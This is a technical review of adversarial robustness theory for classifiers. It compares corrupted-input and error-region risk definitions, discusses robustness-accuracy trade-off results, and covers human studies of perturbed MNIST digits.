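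The number of repetitions depends on the dual VC dimension $d^*$, a related measure that can be as large as $2^{d+1}-1$. About $d^*$ repetitions are enough, and Montasser proves that for some classes every learner needs at least $d^*$ calls to step 3, however much data it has. For $d=10$, that could mean 2,047 calls. For many natural classes $d^*$ is much smaller, and for linear classifiers it equals $d$.

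Unlike earlier bounds, the new bound also does not depend on the number of possible corruptions or on the dimension. When each input has at most $k$ possible corruptions, the best earlier bound included a factor of $\log k$. When the possible corruptions form a ball in $p$ dimensions, the bound in Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025) grew with $p$, even though the learner was compared only with classifiers that withstand a slightly larger ball.

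### Learning under error-region risk

Under error-region risk, such distribution-free guarantees are almost never possible. Gourdeau and colleagues proved that a class of functions on strings of bits is efficiently learnable for all distributions only if it contains just one function, or two that disagree on every input. This holds even if the adversary can flip only one bit. "Efficiently" here means that the number of examples needed grows at most polynomially with the length of the input and the required accuracy and confidence.

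The simplest case uses dictators, functions that copy one bit of the input and ignore the rest. Suppose the ground truth is either $c_1(x)=x_1$ or $c_2(x)=x_2$, and in the data the first two bits are always equal. Both functions give every training example the same label, so no amount of data can distinguish them. If the adversary flips the first bit of any input, they disagree, and whatever the classifier outputs is wrong for one of them. Hence every classifier $h$ satisfies

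$$\mathrm{Risk}^{\mathrm{ER}}_1(h,c_1)+\mathrm{Risk}^{\mathrm{ER}}_1(h,c_2)\geq \mathrm{Risk}^{\mathrm{ER}}_1(c_1,c_2)=1.$$

The learner therefore has an error-region risk of at least 1/2 for one of the two possible ground truths. Its standard risk can be zero, because the disagreements occur only on inputs that never appear without an attack.

The general proof uses a distribution that gives every string a positive probability, but makes the informative ones so rare that a sample of polynomial size will probably contain none. Because every string can occur, the proof avoids the objection that a string with unequal first bits has no meaningful label if such strings never occur naturally. Gourdeau raises a similar concern about duplicated features, and suggests that it may be unfair to expect an algorithm to perform well on them.

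### Why the results do not contradict each other

The two theorems concern different tasks, but a small change to the dictator example gives both tasks the same data. Suppose the first three bits are always equal in the data, and the class contains two functions, $c_1(x)=x_1$ and the majority of the first three bits. The two functions again agree on every original input.

The adversary cannot change the majority with one flip, so the majority function always recovers the original label and has zero corrupted-input risk, whichever function is the ground truth. Low error-region risk also requires the learner to pick the function that is correct after the first bit has been flipped, and the data do not show which one that is. The learner still has a risk of 1/2 or more under at least one of the two possible ground truths.

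This is because a training example provides more information under the corrupted-input definition. If $x$ has label 1, the required answer is 1 throughout its perturbation set, so the learner can treat every perturbed input as another labelled example. Gourdeau calls this "sample inflation". Under the error-region definition, the example gives the correct label only at $x$ itself. Gourdeau shows that distribution-free learning becomes possible again for many classes if the learner can also consult an oracle that checks its classifier throughout each training input's ball.

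If no classifier in the class has zero corrupted-input risk, the positive theorem guarantees only a risk close to the lowest in the class. In the original dictator example, every dictator has a corrupted-input risk of 1, because flipping the bit it copies always changes its output. The lowest risk in the class is therefore 1, and any classifier meets the guarantee.

The definitions agree on learning problems where the adversary cannot change the correct label. Gourdeau and colleagues use such a problem to show that robust learning can take too much computation, even when there is enough data. They start with a computationally hard problem, replace each bit with $2k+1$ copies, and append the correct label as a last bit. An ordinary learner can read the label from the last bit, but an adversary who can flip $k$ bits can change it, so a robust learner has to solve the original problem. The adversary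 cannot change the majority in any group of copies, so the correct label stays the same and the proof works under both definitions.

### How many flips a learner can withstand

Gourdeau and colleagues assume that the distribution is log-Lipschitz, which makes learning under error-region risk easier. Under this assumption, flipping one bit changes an input's probability by at most a fixed factor. The uniform distribution is log-Lipschitz, but the distribution in the dictator example is not, because one flip can turn a possible input into an impossible one.

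For monotone conjunctions under such distributions, the limit is about $\log n$ flips. FIND-S works up to any fixed multiple of $\log n$. If the ground truth requires only a few bits to be 1, examples with label 1 are common enough for FIND-S to identify it exactly. If it requires many, a typical input has too many of them set to 0 for the adversary to flip them all, so the correct label stays 0. FIND-S also outputs 0 on those inputs because it keeps every bit that the ground truth requires.

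The experiment with $n=100$ and $|c|=20$ is an example of the second case. With six flips, the adversary can cause an error only if at most six of the input's 20 required bits are 0, which happens with a probability of about 6%. With ten flips, the probability is about 59%.

No algorithm can efficiently learn conjunctions against an adversary whose number of flips grows faster than $\log n$, even from uniform inputs. Suppose the adversary has 10 flips and there are two possible ground truths, each a conjunction of 20 bits, with no bit in common. In a sample of 100,000 examples, there is an 83% chance that both functions assign 0 to every example, which makes them indistinguishable from the sample. But for more than half of all inputs, the adversary can make one function output 1 while the other still outputs 0. A classifier learned from such an all-0 sample therefore has an error-region risk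 of at least about 1/4 under one of the two ground truths.

Gourdeau's general version of this argument shows that the number of examples must grow at least as fast as $2^{\kappa r}$ for any $\kappa<2$, where $r$ is the number of flips. The same lower bound applies to every class that contains the monotone conjunctions, including linear classifiers.

Parity has no such limit. Any two different parity functions disagree on half of all strings, so under uniform inputs, a learner that outputs a parity function with standard risk below 1/2 has found the ground truth, and its error-region risk is 0 for any number of flips. Gourdeau extends this to all log-Lipschitz distributions. Parity can therefore be learned perfectly under error-region risk, although no classifier can get its corrupted-input risk below 1/2 on uniform inputs.

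### How quickly a small error region spreads

Diochnos and colleagues proved that, under the error-region definition, any classifier that still makes some errors becomes vulnerable once the adversary can flip enough input bits. Their proof covers every classification problem with uniformly distributed inputs and uses an isoperimetric inequality, which limits how compact a set of a given size can be. In the plane, for example, a disc has the shortest boundary for its area.

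The error-region risk at radius $r$ is the share of strings within $r$ flips of the error region. Harper proved in 1966 that, for an error region of a given size, this share is smallest when the region is a Hamming ball. We can therefore find the smallest possible risk at each radius by working out how a ball grows.

Take the ball around the string of all 0s, which contains the strings with at most a certain number of 1s. The number of 1s in a random string has mean $n/2$ and standard deviation $\sqrt n/2$. A ball containing 1% of all strings therefore reaches up to about 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, or $n/2-1.17\sqrt n$. Each flip can add a single 1, so the adversary needs about $1.17\sqrt n$ flips to extend the region to the mean, where it covers half of all strings. In general, raising the risk from $\mu$ to $\mu'$ takes at most about

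$$r\approx\frac{\sqrt n}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(\mu')-\Phi^{-1}(\mu)\big)$$

flips for large $n$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function $\Phi$.

For $n=10{,}000$, flipping about 117 bits (1.2% of them) is enough to raise the error-region risk from 0.01 to 0.5, and flipping twice as many is enough to raise it to 0.99. Diochnos and colleagues also proved a slightly weaker bound that holds for every $n$, with $1.52\sqrt n$ in place of $1.17\sqrt n$.

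Making the classifier more accurate helps little. Reducing its standard risk from one in a hundred to one in a million raises the formula's result only from 117 flips to about 240. The bound applies to every classifier except one with no errors, which has no error region to expand.

These are upper bounds on the number of flips, and fewer can be enough for particular classifiers. The 100-bit conjunction has a standard risk of about one in a million. The formula gives 24 flips for that risk, but ten are enough to bring the conjunction's error-region risk above 1/2. The theorem shows only that a harmful perturbation exists. Gourdeau cites later work showing that for product distributions, in which the bits are independent, an adversary can find one in polynomial time with a number of flips proportional to $\sqrt n$.

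Diochnos and colleagues caution that their bounds do not cover the distributions that produce images or speech. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody extended the approach in 2019 to normal Lévy families, a broader group of distributions in which most inputs also lie close to any sizeable set.

The same inequality applies to the set of inputs with a given correct label. Suppose exactly half of all strings have label 1. With $1.17\sqrt n$ flips, the adversary can reach that set from all but about 1% of strings, and the same is true of the set with label 0. It can therefore change the correct label of at least about 98% of inputs. For $n=10{,}000$ and 117 flips, a perfect classifier for any such problem has a corrupted-input risk of at least about 0.98 and an error-region risk of zero.

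## Does robustness conflict with accuracy, or does the definition create the conflict?

Training a network to resist attacks usually makes it less accurate on unaltered images. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, trained CIFAR-10 networks against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. Accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 41.93%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 92.20% to 79.57%. Training against smaller perturbations reduced accuracy on unaltered images less, and on MNIST a limit of 0.1 did not reduce it at all.

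Tsipras and colleagues argued that some of this loss of accuracy may be unavoidable, and proved that it is for a simple model. Critics replied that the proof depends on comparing the classifier's answer with the original input's label.

### A model in which the two goals conflict

In the model, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One strong feature, $x_1$, equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. There are also $d$ weak features, each normally distributed with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1.

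Suppose $d=10{,}000$, $\eta=0.03$ and $p=0.95$. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label 51.2% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 matches it 99.87% of the time. The strong feature alone matches it 95% of the time.

The adversary can change every feature by up to $\varepsilon=2\eta=0.06$. That is far too little to reverse the strong feature, but it is enough to shift the mean of each weak feature from $0.03$ to $-0.03$, or vice versa, which gives the weak features exactly the distribution of the other class.

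Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with standard accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has

$$\text{robust accuracy}\leq\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

For $p=0.95$ and $\delta=0.01$, the bound is $19\times0.01=0.19$. A classifier that correctly labels 99% of unaltered inputs can therefore withstand the adversary on at most 19% of inputs.

To check the theorem, let $e_A$ be the classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs whose strong feature matches the label, and $e_B$ its error rate on unaltered inputs whose strong feature does not. The classifier's standard risk is $p\,e_A+(1-p)\,e_B$, which is at most $\delta$.

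Now take an input with label $+1$ and strong feature $+1$, and shift its weak features. It looks just like an unaltered input with label $-1$ whose strong feature happens to be wrong. The classifier recovers the original $+1$ only when it would have misclassified that other input, which has probability $e_B$ when averaged over both labels. If the strong feature was wrong to begin with, every feature now points to the wrong class, and the classifier recovers the label with probability $e_A$. Since $p\geq1/2$,

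$$\text{robust accuracy}\leq p\,e_B+(1-p)\,e_A\leq\frac{p}{1-p}\big[(1-p)\,e_B+p\,e_A\big]\leq\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

The argument does not depend on the training data, so more data cannot help. The bound is also tight at $\delta=0.05$, where it equals 95%, because a classifier that uses only the strong feature achieves it.

The result remains influential. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents it as an informal theorem that every robust classifier must ignore the weak features and have lower standard accuracy.

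### What is the correct label of the shifted input?

The model gives the odds of the two labels at any unaltered input:

$$\ln\frac{\Pr(y=+1\mid x)}{\Pr(y=-1\mid x)}=x_1\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+2\eta\sum_{i=2}^{d+1}x_i.$$

The strong feature contributes about $+2.9$ or $-2.9$. For a typical input with label $+1$, the weak features contribute 18 before the shift and $-18$ after it. Even if the strong feature is still $+1$, the total after the shift is about $-15$. An unaltered input with these values would be about 3.5 million times as likely to have the label $-1$ as $+1$.

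Suppose the ground truth is the more probable label at each point. The adversary can then change the correct label of about 99.4% of inputs, and most of the failures that the theorem counts are correct answers. The two definitions rank the main classifiers in opposite orders:

| Classifier | Standard accuracy | 1 − corrupted-input risk | 1 − error-region risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs the more probable label | 99.95% | 0.6% | 100% |
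| Outputs the strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0.6% |

The second classifier keeps its original answer after the shift, although almost all the evidence now favours the other label. The corrupted-input definition does not count these errors. If they are counted, accuracy and robustness do not conflict, because the first classifier is the best on both.

If the task is to recover the original label, as in the bonus example, robustness does conflict with accuracy. The adversary could shift the weak features by only $\eta$, which gives them a mean of zero for both classes. They then carry no information about the original label, so no classifier can guarantee more than 95% accuracy. A classifier that guarantees 95% has to give up nearly five percentage points of standard accuracy.

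Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that their model rests on the implicit assumption that no classifier is both robust and very accurate. They suggest that real data may be similar, since people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because networks use brittle features that people ignore. If people respond only to the strong feature and their judgement is the ground truth, the shift leaves the correct label unchanged and the attack causes real errors. But human judgement then disagrees with 5% of the labels in the data, which standard accuracy still counts as correct. In that case, robustness and accuracy conflict because they are measured against different labels.

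The same question arises for *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026), which analyses training examples whose signal is weaker than the perturbation limit. In its model, adding more such examples raises standard accuracy on similar test inputs but lowers robust accuracy. The adversary can reverse the average signal in such an input, so a classifier that has learned to use the signal will predict the other class.

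### Requiring the label to stay the same

In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala and colleagues blame the apparent conflict on the definition. They introduce a base classifier $g$, such as human vision, and count a perturbation as adversarial only if $g$ gives the original and perturbed inputs the same label. The classifier $f$ must also have agreed with $g$ before the attack and disagree afterwards. Their adversarial risk is

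$$R_{\mathrm{adv}}(f)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\substack{\|\delta\|\leq\varepsilon\\ g(x+\delta)=g(x)}}\big(\mathbf 1[f(x+\delta)\neq g(x)]-\mathbf 1[f(x)\neq g(x)]\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The second term removes errors that were already present. By contrast, *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* treats a misclassified input as having an adversarial perturbation of size zero.

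Their main theorem assumes that $g$ is Bayes optimal, meaning that no classifier has a lower standard risk. Any classifier that minimizes

$$\mathrm{Risk}(f)+\lambda R_{\mathrm{adv}}(f)$$

over all possible classifiers is then also Bayes optimal, whatever weight $\lambda\geq0$ we give to robustness. The adversarial risk cannot be negative, because the adversary may leave the input alone, and it is zero for $g$ itself. So $g$ minimizes both terms at once, and a classifier with a higher standard risk must have a higher total.

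In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, this definition excludes almost all the successful attacks on the most accurate classifier as false alarms, so that classifier has an adversarial risk of zero. But the classifier that uses only the strong feature also has an adversarial risk of zero, because its output never changes and the definition does not count missed errors.

Suggala and colleagues also show when the conflict disappears under the usual definition. If their margin condition holds, some Bayes optimal classifier almost never changes its output within the perturbation set, so its corrupted-input risk equals its standard risk. No classifier can have a corrupted-input risk below its own standard risk, so this one minimizes both risks.

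This argument also holds when labels are noisy. In one experiment, Suggala and colleagues drew inputs from two squares separated by a gap of width 2, and gave 30% of the inputs in each square the other square's label. Linear classifiers trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 1 still had the lowest possible standard risk, 0.3. The standard risk rose when the perturbations were larger and $\lambda$ was large.

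They also prove a partial converse. If no Bayes optimal classifier satisfies the margin condition, a large enough $\lambda$ produces classifiers that are not Bayes optimal. This does not show that ordinary adversarial training, where $\lambda=1$, has to sacrifice accuracy. Under the usual definition, their adversarial term is the corrupted-input risk minus the standard risk, so the total is

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{Risk}(f)+\lambda\,\mathrm{Risk}^{\mathrm{CI}}(f).$$

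When $\lambda$ is greater than 1, this formula rewards errors on unaltered inputs. At $\lambda=1$, a perfect classifier can still be optimal without the margin condition, as in the threshold example.

### Overlapping classes of unequal size

Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, worked out exactly when the conflict arises for two overlapping Gaussian classes. The classes have means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same unit variance in every direction, and a share $\pi$ of the inputs belongs to the positive class. For ℓ2 perturbations of size $\varepsilon<\|\mu\|_2$, the classifier with the lowest corrupted-input risk outputs the sign of

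$$\Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{\|\mu\|_2}\Big)\langle x,\mu\rangle-\tfrac12\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

If the classes are equally common, the last term is zero, and the sign does not depend on $\varepsilon$. The same classifier then minimizes both risks, even though the adversary can change which label is more probable for many inputs.

When one class is more common, the best threshold depends on $\varepsilon$. Suppose $\|\mu\|_2=1$, $\varepsilon=0.5$ and 20% of inputs are positive, an example that Dobriban and colleagues plot. Their formulas give these risks:

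| Classifier | Outputs $+1$ when $\langle x,\mu\rangle$ exceeds | Standard risk | Corrupted-input risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest standard risk | 0.69 | 11.2% | 20.8% |
| Lowest corrupted-input risk | 1.39 | 13.7% | 18.6% |
| Always outputs $-1$ | never | 20% | 20% |

Moving the threshold away from the larger class protects more inputs in that class than it exposes in the smaller class. Dobriban and colleagues prove that no classifier minimizes both risks in this setting, however large the network or the training set. This is a real limit if the goal is to recover the original class. But the adversary can change which label is more probable for about 15.5% of inputs. If the more probable label is the ground truth, the classifier in the first row has an error-region risk of zero.

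With three classes, a classifier that never outputs one of them can have a lower corrupted-input risk than the Bayes optimal classifier. Dobriban and colleagues give an example with classes centred at $-\mu$, 0 and $\mu$, where the classifier with the lower risk never outputs the middle class, which makes up 30% of the data.

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, regard this kind of result as a flaw in the definition. They point out that a model that gives the true probability of each label at every input need not be optimal under the usual robust training objective, because that objective encourages the model to give the same probabilities throughout the ball, even where the true probabilities change. *A Fundamental Accuracy–Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification* (2024) derives a general conflict from a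 similar cause. If no nearly optimal predictor is smooth, making a predictor robust reduces its accuracy even with unlimited data.

For small perturbations, the distortion is limited. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, compare the boundary of the Bayes optimal classifier with that of a classifier that minimizes corrupted-input risk over all possible classifiers. They prove that, within any bounded region, the two boundaries are at most a constant times $\varepsilon$ apart if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times $\sqrt\varepsilon$ apart if it has corners. They assume that the classes' densities are continuous and cross at a clear angle at the boundary.

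The Gaussian example fits the smooth case. Its threshold moves by 0.69 when $\varepsilon=0.5$, by 0.077 when $\varepsilon=0.1$ and by 0.007 when $\varepsilon=0.01$. But the theorem doesn't limit how many inputs change sides when the boundary moves. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, shifts of 0.06 per feature were enough to affect almost every input.

### Conflicts that remain when labels are preserved

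Accuracy can also fall when every allowed perturbation preserves the correct label. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, argue that this case is more relevant for images, because researchers usually consider perturbations too small for people to notice. They object that the adversary can change the best possible answer in earlier examples, including the model of Tsipras and colleagues and an example in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019). In the latter, a function that is constant within every perturbation set must be constant everywhere, so it cannot also be accurate.

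Raghunathan and colleagues give an example of a regression problem in which the correct answer is the input rounded to the nearest whole number. Nearly all inputs are already whole numbers $0,1,2,\dots$. The adversary can add or subtract some $\varepsilon<1/2$, which never changes the rounded value.

An ordinary learner with 40 noisy examples fits a straight line, which is nearly right at every whole number, including those missing from the training data. Adversarial training requires the fitted function to be flat around each training example, so the learner fits a staircase with steps only where it has data, and is less accurate at the whole numbers in between. With 25,000 examples, the training data include every whole number, and the staircase becomes more accurate than the line.

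In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020), the same group show that even noise-free, correctly labelled perturbations can do harm. A version of their three-feature example takes only a few lines:

1. The correct answer is $x_1+x_3$, so the true weights are $(1,0,1)$.
2. The only training input is $(0,0,1)$, with answer 1. The smallest weights that fit it are $(0,0,1)$.
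3. Add the perturbed input $(1,1,0)$, whose correct answer is also 1. The smallest weights that fit both are $(0.5,0.5,1)$.

The learner has correctly given the first feature some weight but wrongly given the second the same weight. If the features are independent with mean zero, and their variances are 1 and 10 respectively, the average squared error rises from 1 to $0.25+2.5=2.75$. Enough training data would determine all three weights and remove the problem.

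Unlabelled data can also help. In robust self-training, an ordinary model first labels a large set of unlabelled inputs, and adversarial training then uses them alongside the original examples. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in noise-free linear regression the method achieves the best possible robust error without raising the standard error above that of ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, robust self-training improved both standard and robust accuracy over plain adversarial training at every training-set size they tried.

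The evidence from images is mixed. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved standard accuracy when training data were scarce, especially on MNIST, and reduced it when data were plentiful. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the drop in standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrank as the training set grew, and that there was no drop on MNIST. They attribute the disagreement on MNIST to a different initialization of the network.

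Their CIFAR-10 network reached 100% accuracy on the training images, with and without attacks, but only 87.3% on unaltered test images, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. They take this as evidence that the network was flexible enough to fit the training data but generalized worse. The result does not show that the perturbations preserved the correct labels, since a flexible network can fit the original labels even if the perturbations changed the correct ones.

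More recent results are consistent with a shortage of data causing the loss of accuracy. The leading network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, which had extra synthetic training images, was only 1.1 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than the ordinarily trained network. But the two networks had different training data, so the comparison is not controlled.

Stronger perturbations during training can still reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports an experiment with ReBAT, a variant of adversarial training. Raising the perturbation limit late in training lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 82.09% to 77.57%, while accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 50.72% to 50.91%. These figures don't show whether the drop came from a shortage of data or from perturbations that changed the correct label. *Interpolation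 can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021) notes that training perturbations that cross the true boundary act like label noise, and therefore studies them separately from perturbations that do not.

Accuracy can also take less data than robustness. Ranade and Sahai (2026), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, study a regression problem with one informative direction and many irrelevant ones. When there are 50,000 irrelevant directions and the informative one has 100 times the variance of any other, the best linear combination of the training examples starts to predict well after about five examples. It still puts some weight on irrelevant directions. Random test inputs rarely line up with this weight, but an adversary can choose a perturbation that does, without changing the correct answer. Reducing this vulnerability takes more training examples.

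Restricting the class of classifiers can make robustness conflict with accuracy even with unlimited data. In 2019 work summarized by Morris and colleagues, Nakkiran proved for one problem that no linear classifier has both low standard risk and low robust risk, and attributed this to the simplicity of the class. Suggala and colleagues give an example in which the attacks preserve the correct label. That label depends on the sum of $d$ equally informative features, but the classifier is allowed to use only half of them.

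With $d=10{,}000$ features, the best such classifier is 84% accurate, compared with 92% for the best classifier that uses all the features. The adversary can shift every feature the restricted classifier uses by 0.05 in one direction and every other feature by 0.05 in the opposite direction. This changes neither the total nor the correct label, but it makes the restricted classifier wrong on more than 99% of inputs. A classifier that always gives the same answer would be immune to this attack, but only 50% accurate. The classifier that uses all the features is also immune, and it keeps its 92% accuracy.

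## Do the perturbation limits used on images change the correct label?

Corrupted-input risk and error-region risk can differ only on inputs where an allowed perturbation can change the correct label. Nobody can compute how common such inputs are among photographs or handwritten digits, so researchers have instead measured distances between images in standard data sets and shown altered images to people. The distances suggest that allowed perturbations don't change the correct label, but people's answers often suggest that they can.

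### Differently labelled images are far apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found the nearest differently labelled training image for every training and test image in four data sets. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The smallest ℓ∞ distances were:

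| Data set | Perturbation limit $\varepsilon$ | $2\varepsilon$ | Closest pair of training images | Closest test and training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Except for a handful of duplicates and very noisy images in the last two data sets, all differently labelled images are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, so the balls of radius $\varepsilon$ around them do not overlap.

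Yang and colleagues prove that a perfectly robust classifier exists whenever the classes are at least $2r$ apart. This classifier measures the distance from $x'$ to the nearest original of each class and outputs the closest class. If $x'$ is within $r$ of an original with label $y$, every other class is at least $r$ away from $x'$, so $y$ is the closest class. They conclude that robustness and accuracy need not conflict on such data, and that current training methods cause the loss of accuracy.

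They acknowledge that they measured only samples, not the whole distribution. Even if the distribution were perfectly separated, the correct label could still change within a ball. For example, the ball around a 3 may contain images of a 5 that appear in no data set, and the nearest-class rule would label them 3.

The ℓ∞ distance is also a poor measure of how alike two digits look. Because MNIST images are nearly black and white, shifting a 3 sideways by one pixel typically gives an image at a distance of almost 1 from the original, although it is still a 3. An adversary can change many pixels by a moderate amount and stay much closer to the original.

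Mądry and colleagues used a limit of $\varepsilon=0.3$ on MNIST. The classes remain separated at this limit because twice the limit, 0.6, is less than 0.737, the smallest distance between images with different labels. Even so, when Tramèr and colleagues altered digits within this limit, people gave about a fifth of them a new label.

### Turning one digit into another

Tramèr and colleagues created their altered digits without using the classifiers they later tested. For the ℓ∞ distance, the procedure had three steps:

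1. Choose an original test image and a target digit that tends to give convincing results, such as a 7 or a 4 for an original 1.
2. Rotate, shift, shear and resize training images of the target digit, and find the version closest to the original.
3. Move each pixel of the original towards that version by at most $\varepsilon$.

With $\varepsilon=0.3$, a pixel that is white (1) in the original digit and black (0) in the target fades to 0.7, and a pixel that is black in the original and white in the target brightens to 0.3. The original's strokes are still much brighter than the target's. With $\varepsilon=0.4$, the values are 0.6 and 0.4, which makes the two digits much harder to tell apart.

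For the Hamming distance, they also started from the closest transformed image of another digit, but copied only some of the differences. They grouped the pixels that changed substantially into clusters and tried every combination of clusters. To help choose a result, they used a generative network to score how plausible each one was as a digit. This method roughly halved the number of changed pixels, and the successful images differed from their originals in about 26 pixels on average.

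The researchers made 100 images with each automated attack. One of them also altered 50 random test images by hand, using an editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the people gave the image the same new label. Everyone agreed on the labels of 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two.

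| Limit | Method | Images that people relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| No alteration | none | 0% |
| Hamming, about 25 pixels | automated | 55% |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | automated | 21% |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | automated | 37% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | by hand | 88% |

Apart from sampling error, these rates are lower bounds on the share of digits whose label an adversary can change. Editing by hand succeeded more than twice as often as the automated method at a perturbation limit of 0.4, but about as often at 0.3.

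Some failed attacks still made the digit unclear. For the Hamming attack, the paper reports 34 images on which people agreed on the original label and 18 with no consensus. With the 55 successes, these add up to 107, but there were only 100 images, so at least one of the counts must be wrong.

### Robust networks kept the old label

Tramèr and colleagues next checked whether classifiers followed the change. They used only images for which the most common human answer was a new digit, and measured how often each network gave that answer:

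| Network | Hamming attack | ℓ∞, 0.3 | ℓ∞, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ limit 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 limit 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| Binary-ABS, a defence by Schott and colleagues | 47% | 0% | 8% |

The ordinary network agreed with people most often in all three columns, though each column covers only a few dozen images. Binary-ABS had a robust accuracy of 60% at $\varepsilon=0.4$ when scored against the original labels, but it agreed with people on only 8% of the relabelled digits at the same limit.

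Training against larger perturbations made this problem worse. Even networks trained with limits below 0.1 did worse than the ordinary network on the relabelled digits. Unlike resistance to ordinary attacks, the effect extended to perturbations larger than the training limit. A network trained at 0.2 was only 6% accurate under a PGD attack at 0.3, yet it was more likely than the ordinary network to keep the old label on digits relabelled at 0.3 and above.

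A certificate does not protect against perturbations that change the correct label. In 2019, Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained a network that provably outputs the original label throughout the ball for 87% of MNIST test images at $\varepsilon=0.4$. For the 100 automatically altered images at that limit, including those to which people still gave the original label, the network matched the original label on 96% and the human label on 63% (60% according to the paper's introduction). For the 50 images altered by hand, it matched the human label on only 12%.

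These results give a rough lower bound on the network's error-region risk. The share of images whose label can change is at most the sum of the two risks. If that share is 88% and the corrupted-input risk is at most 13%, then

$$\mathrm{Risk}^{\mathrm{ER}}_{0.4}\geq 0.88-0.13=0.75.$$

The 88% comes from only 50 images, so it could easily be off by ten percentage points, but the bound would still be high. A classifier that always agreed with people would have an error-region risk of zero but a robust accuracy of at most about 12%, so it would rank far below the certified network on the standard measure.

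Such a network can still do well on ordinary test images because nothing in MNIST resembles the altered digits. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, so none looks like a fading 3 with a faint 5 drawn through it. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that networks can therefore rely on cues that predict the label only in such uniform data. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, and changes of up to 0.4 per pixel do not affect that number much.

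They illustrate this with a simple model. One feature, equal to $+1/2$ or $-1/2$, determines the correct label. A second feature, equal to $+1$ or $-1$, almost always has the same sign as the first in the cleaned-up data but has little to do with the label elsewhere. A classifier that uses only the second feature gives the same answer under any ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 0.99. But an adversary can make it wrong on every input, because a change of slightly more than 1/2 can reverse the first feature's sign, and with it the correct label, without changing the classifier's answer.

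In 2019, Jacobsen, Behrmann, Zemel and Bethge proposed a definition of invariance examples that set no limit on the size of the change but required an intermediate layer's output to stay the same. Tramèr and colleagues later added a limit because their definition considered only the network's final answer. Without a limit, an attack on an 8 could replace it with an unaltered image of another digit that the network already mistakes for an 8.

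### Why a different limit does not solve the problem

Tramèr and colleagues trace these failures to a mismatch between distance and appearance. They call a distance $d$ aligned with the ground truth if every input is closer to all inputs with the same label than to any input with a different label:

$$c(x)=c(x_1)\neq c(x_2)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad d(x,x_1)<d(x,x_2).$$

The usual distances are not aligned in this sense. In one of their examples, replacing a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple changes the image by 19 in ℓ2 distance, but random noise of the same size is imperceptible. A classifier that withstands all changes of size 19 must still label the pineapple image "goldfinch". If the limit is lower, the noise may change the classifier's label.

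Let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the correct label of an image $x$. If a classifier must give the same answer for every perturbation up to a limit above $\varepsilon^*(x)$, it will make at least one error. A limit at or below $\varepsilon^*(x)$ can leave the classifier vulnerable to larger perturbations that preserve the correct label. The right limit also varies from image to image, but benchmarks use the same limit for all of them.

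An aligned distance would avoid this problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove in their Lemma 4 that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification problem perfectly. With an aligned distance, we could store one correctly labelled example of each class and give every new input the label of the closest example. That label would be correct because alignment makes the stored example from the input's own class closer than all the others. Conversely, given a perfect classifier, we could construct an aligned distance by setting it to 0 between inputs with the same label and to 1 between all others.

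The lemma does not show that any particular limit is too large. Alignment requires every 3 to be closer to every other 3, however differently written, than to any other digit, whereas label preservation requires only that no image within a small distance of an original has a different label. For example, the ℓ∞ distance is not aligned, but changing each colour value in a photograph by 1/255 would hardly ever alter what it shows. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a given limit preserves labels.

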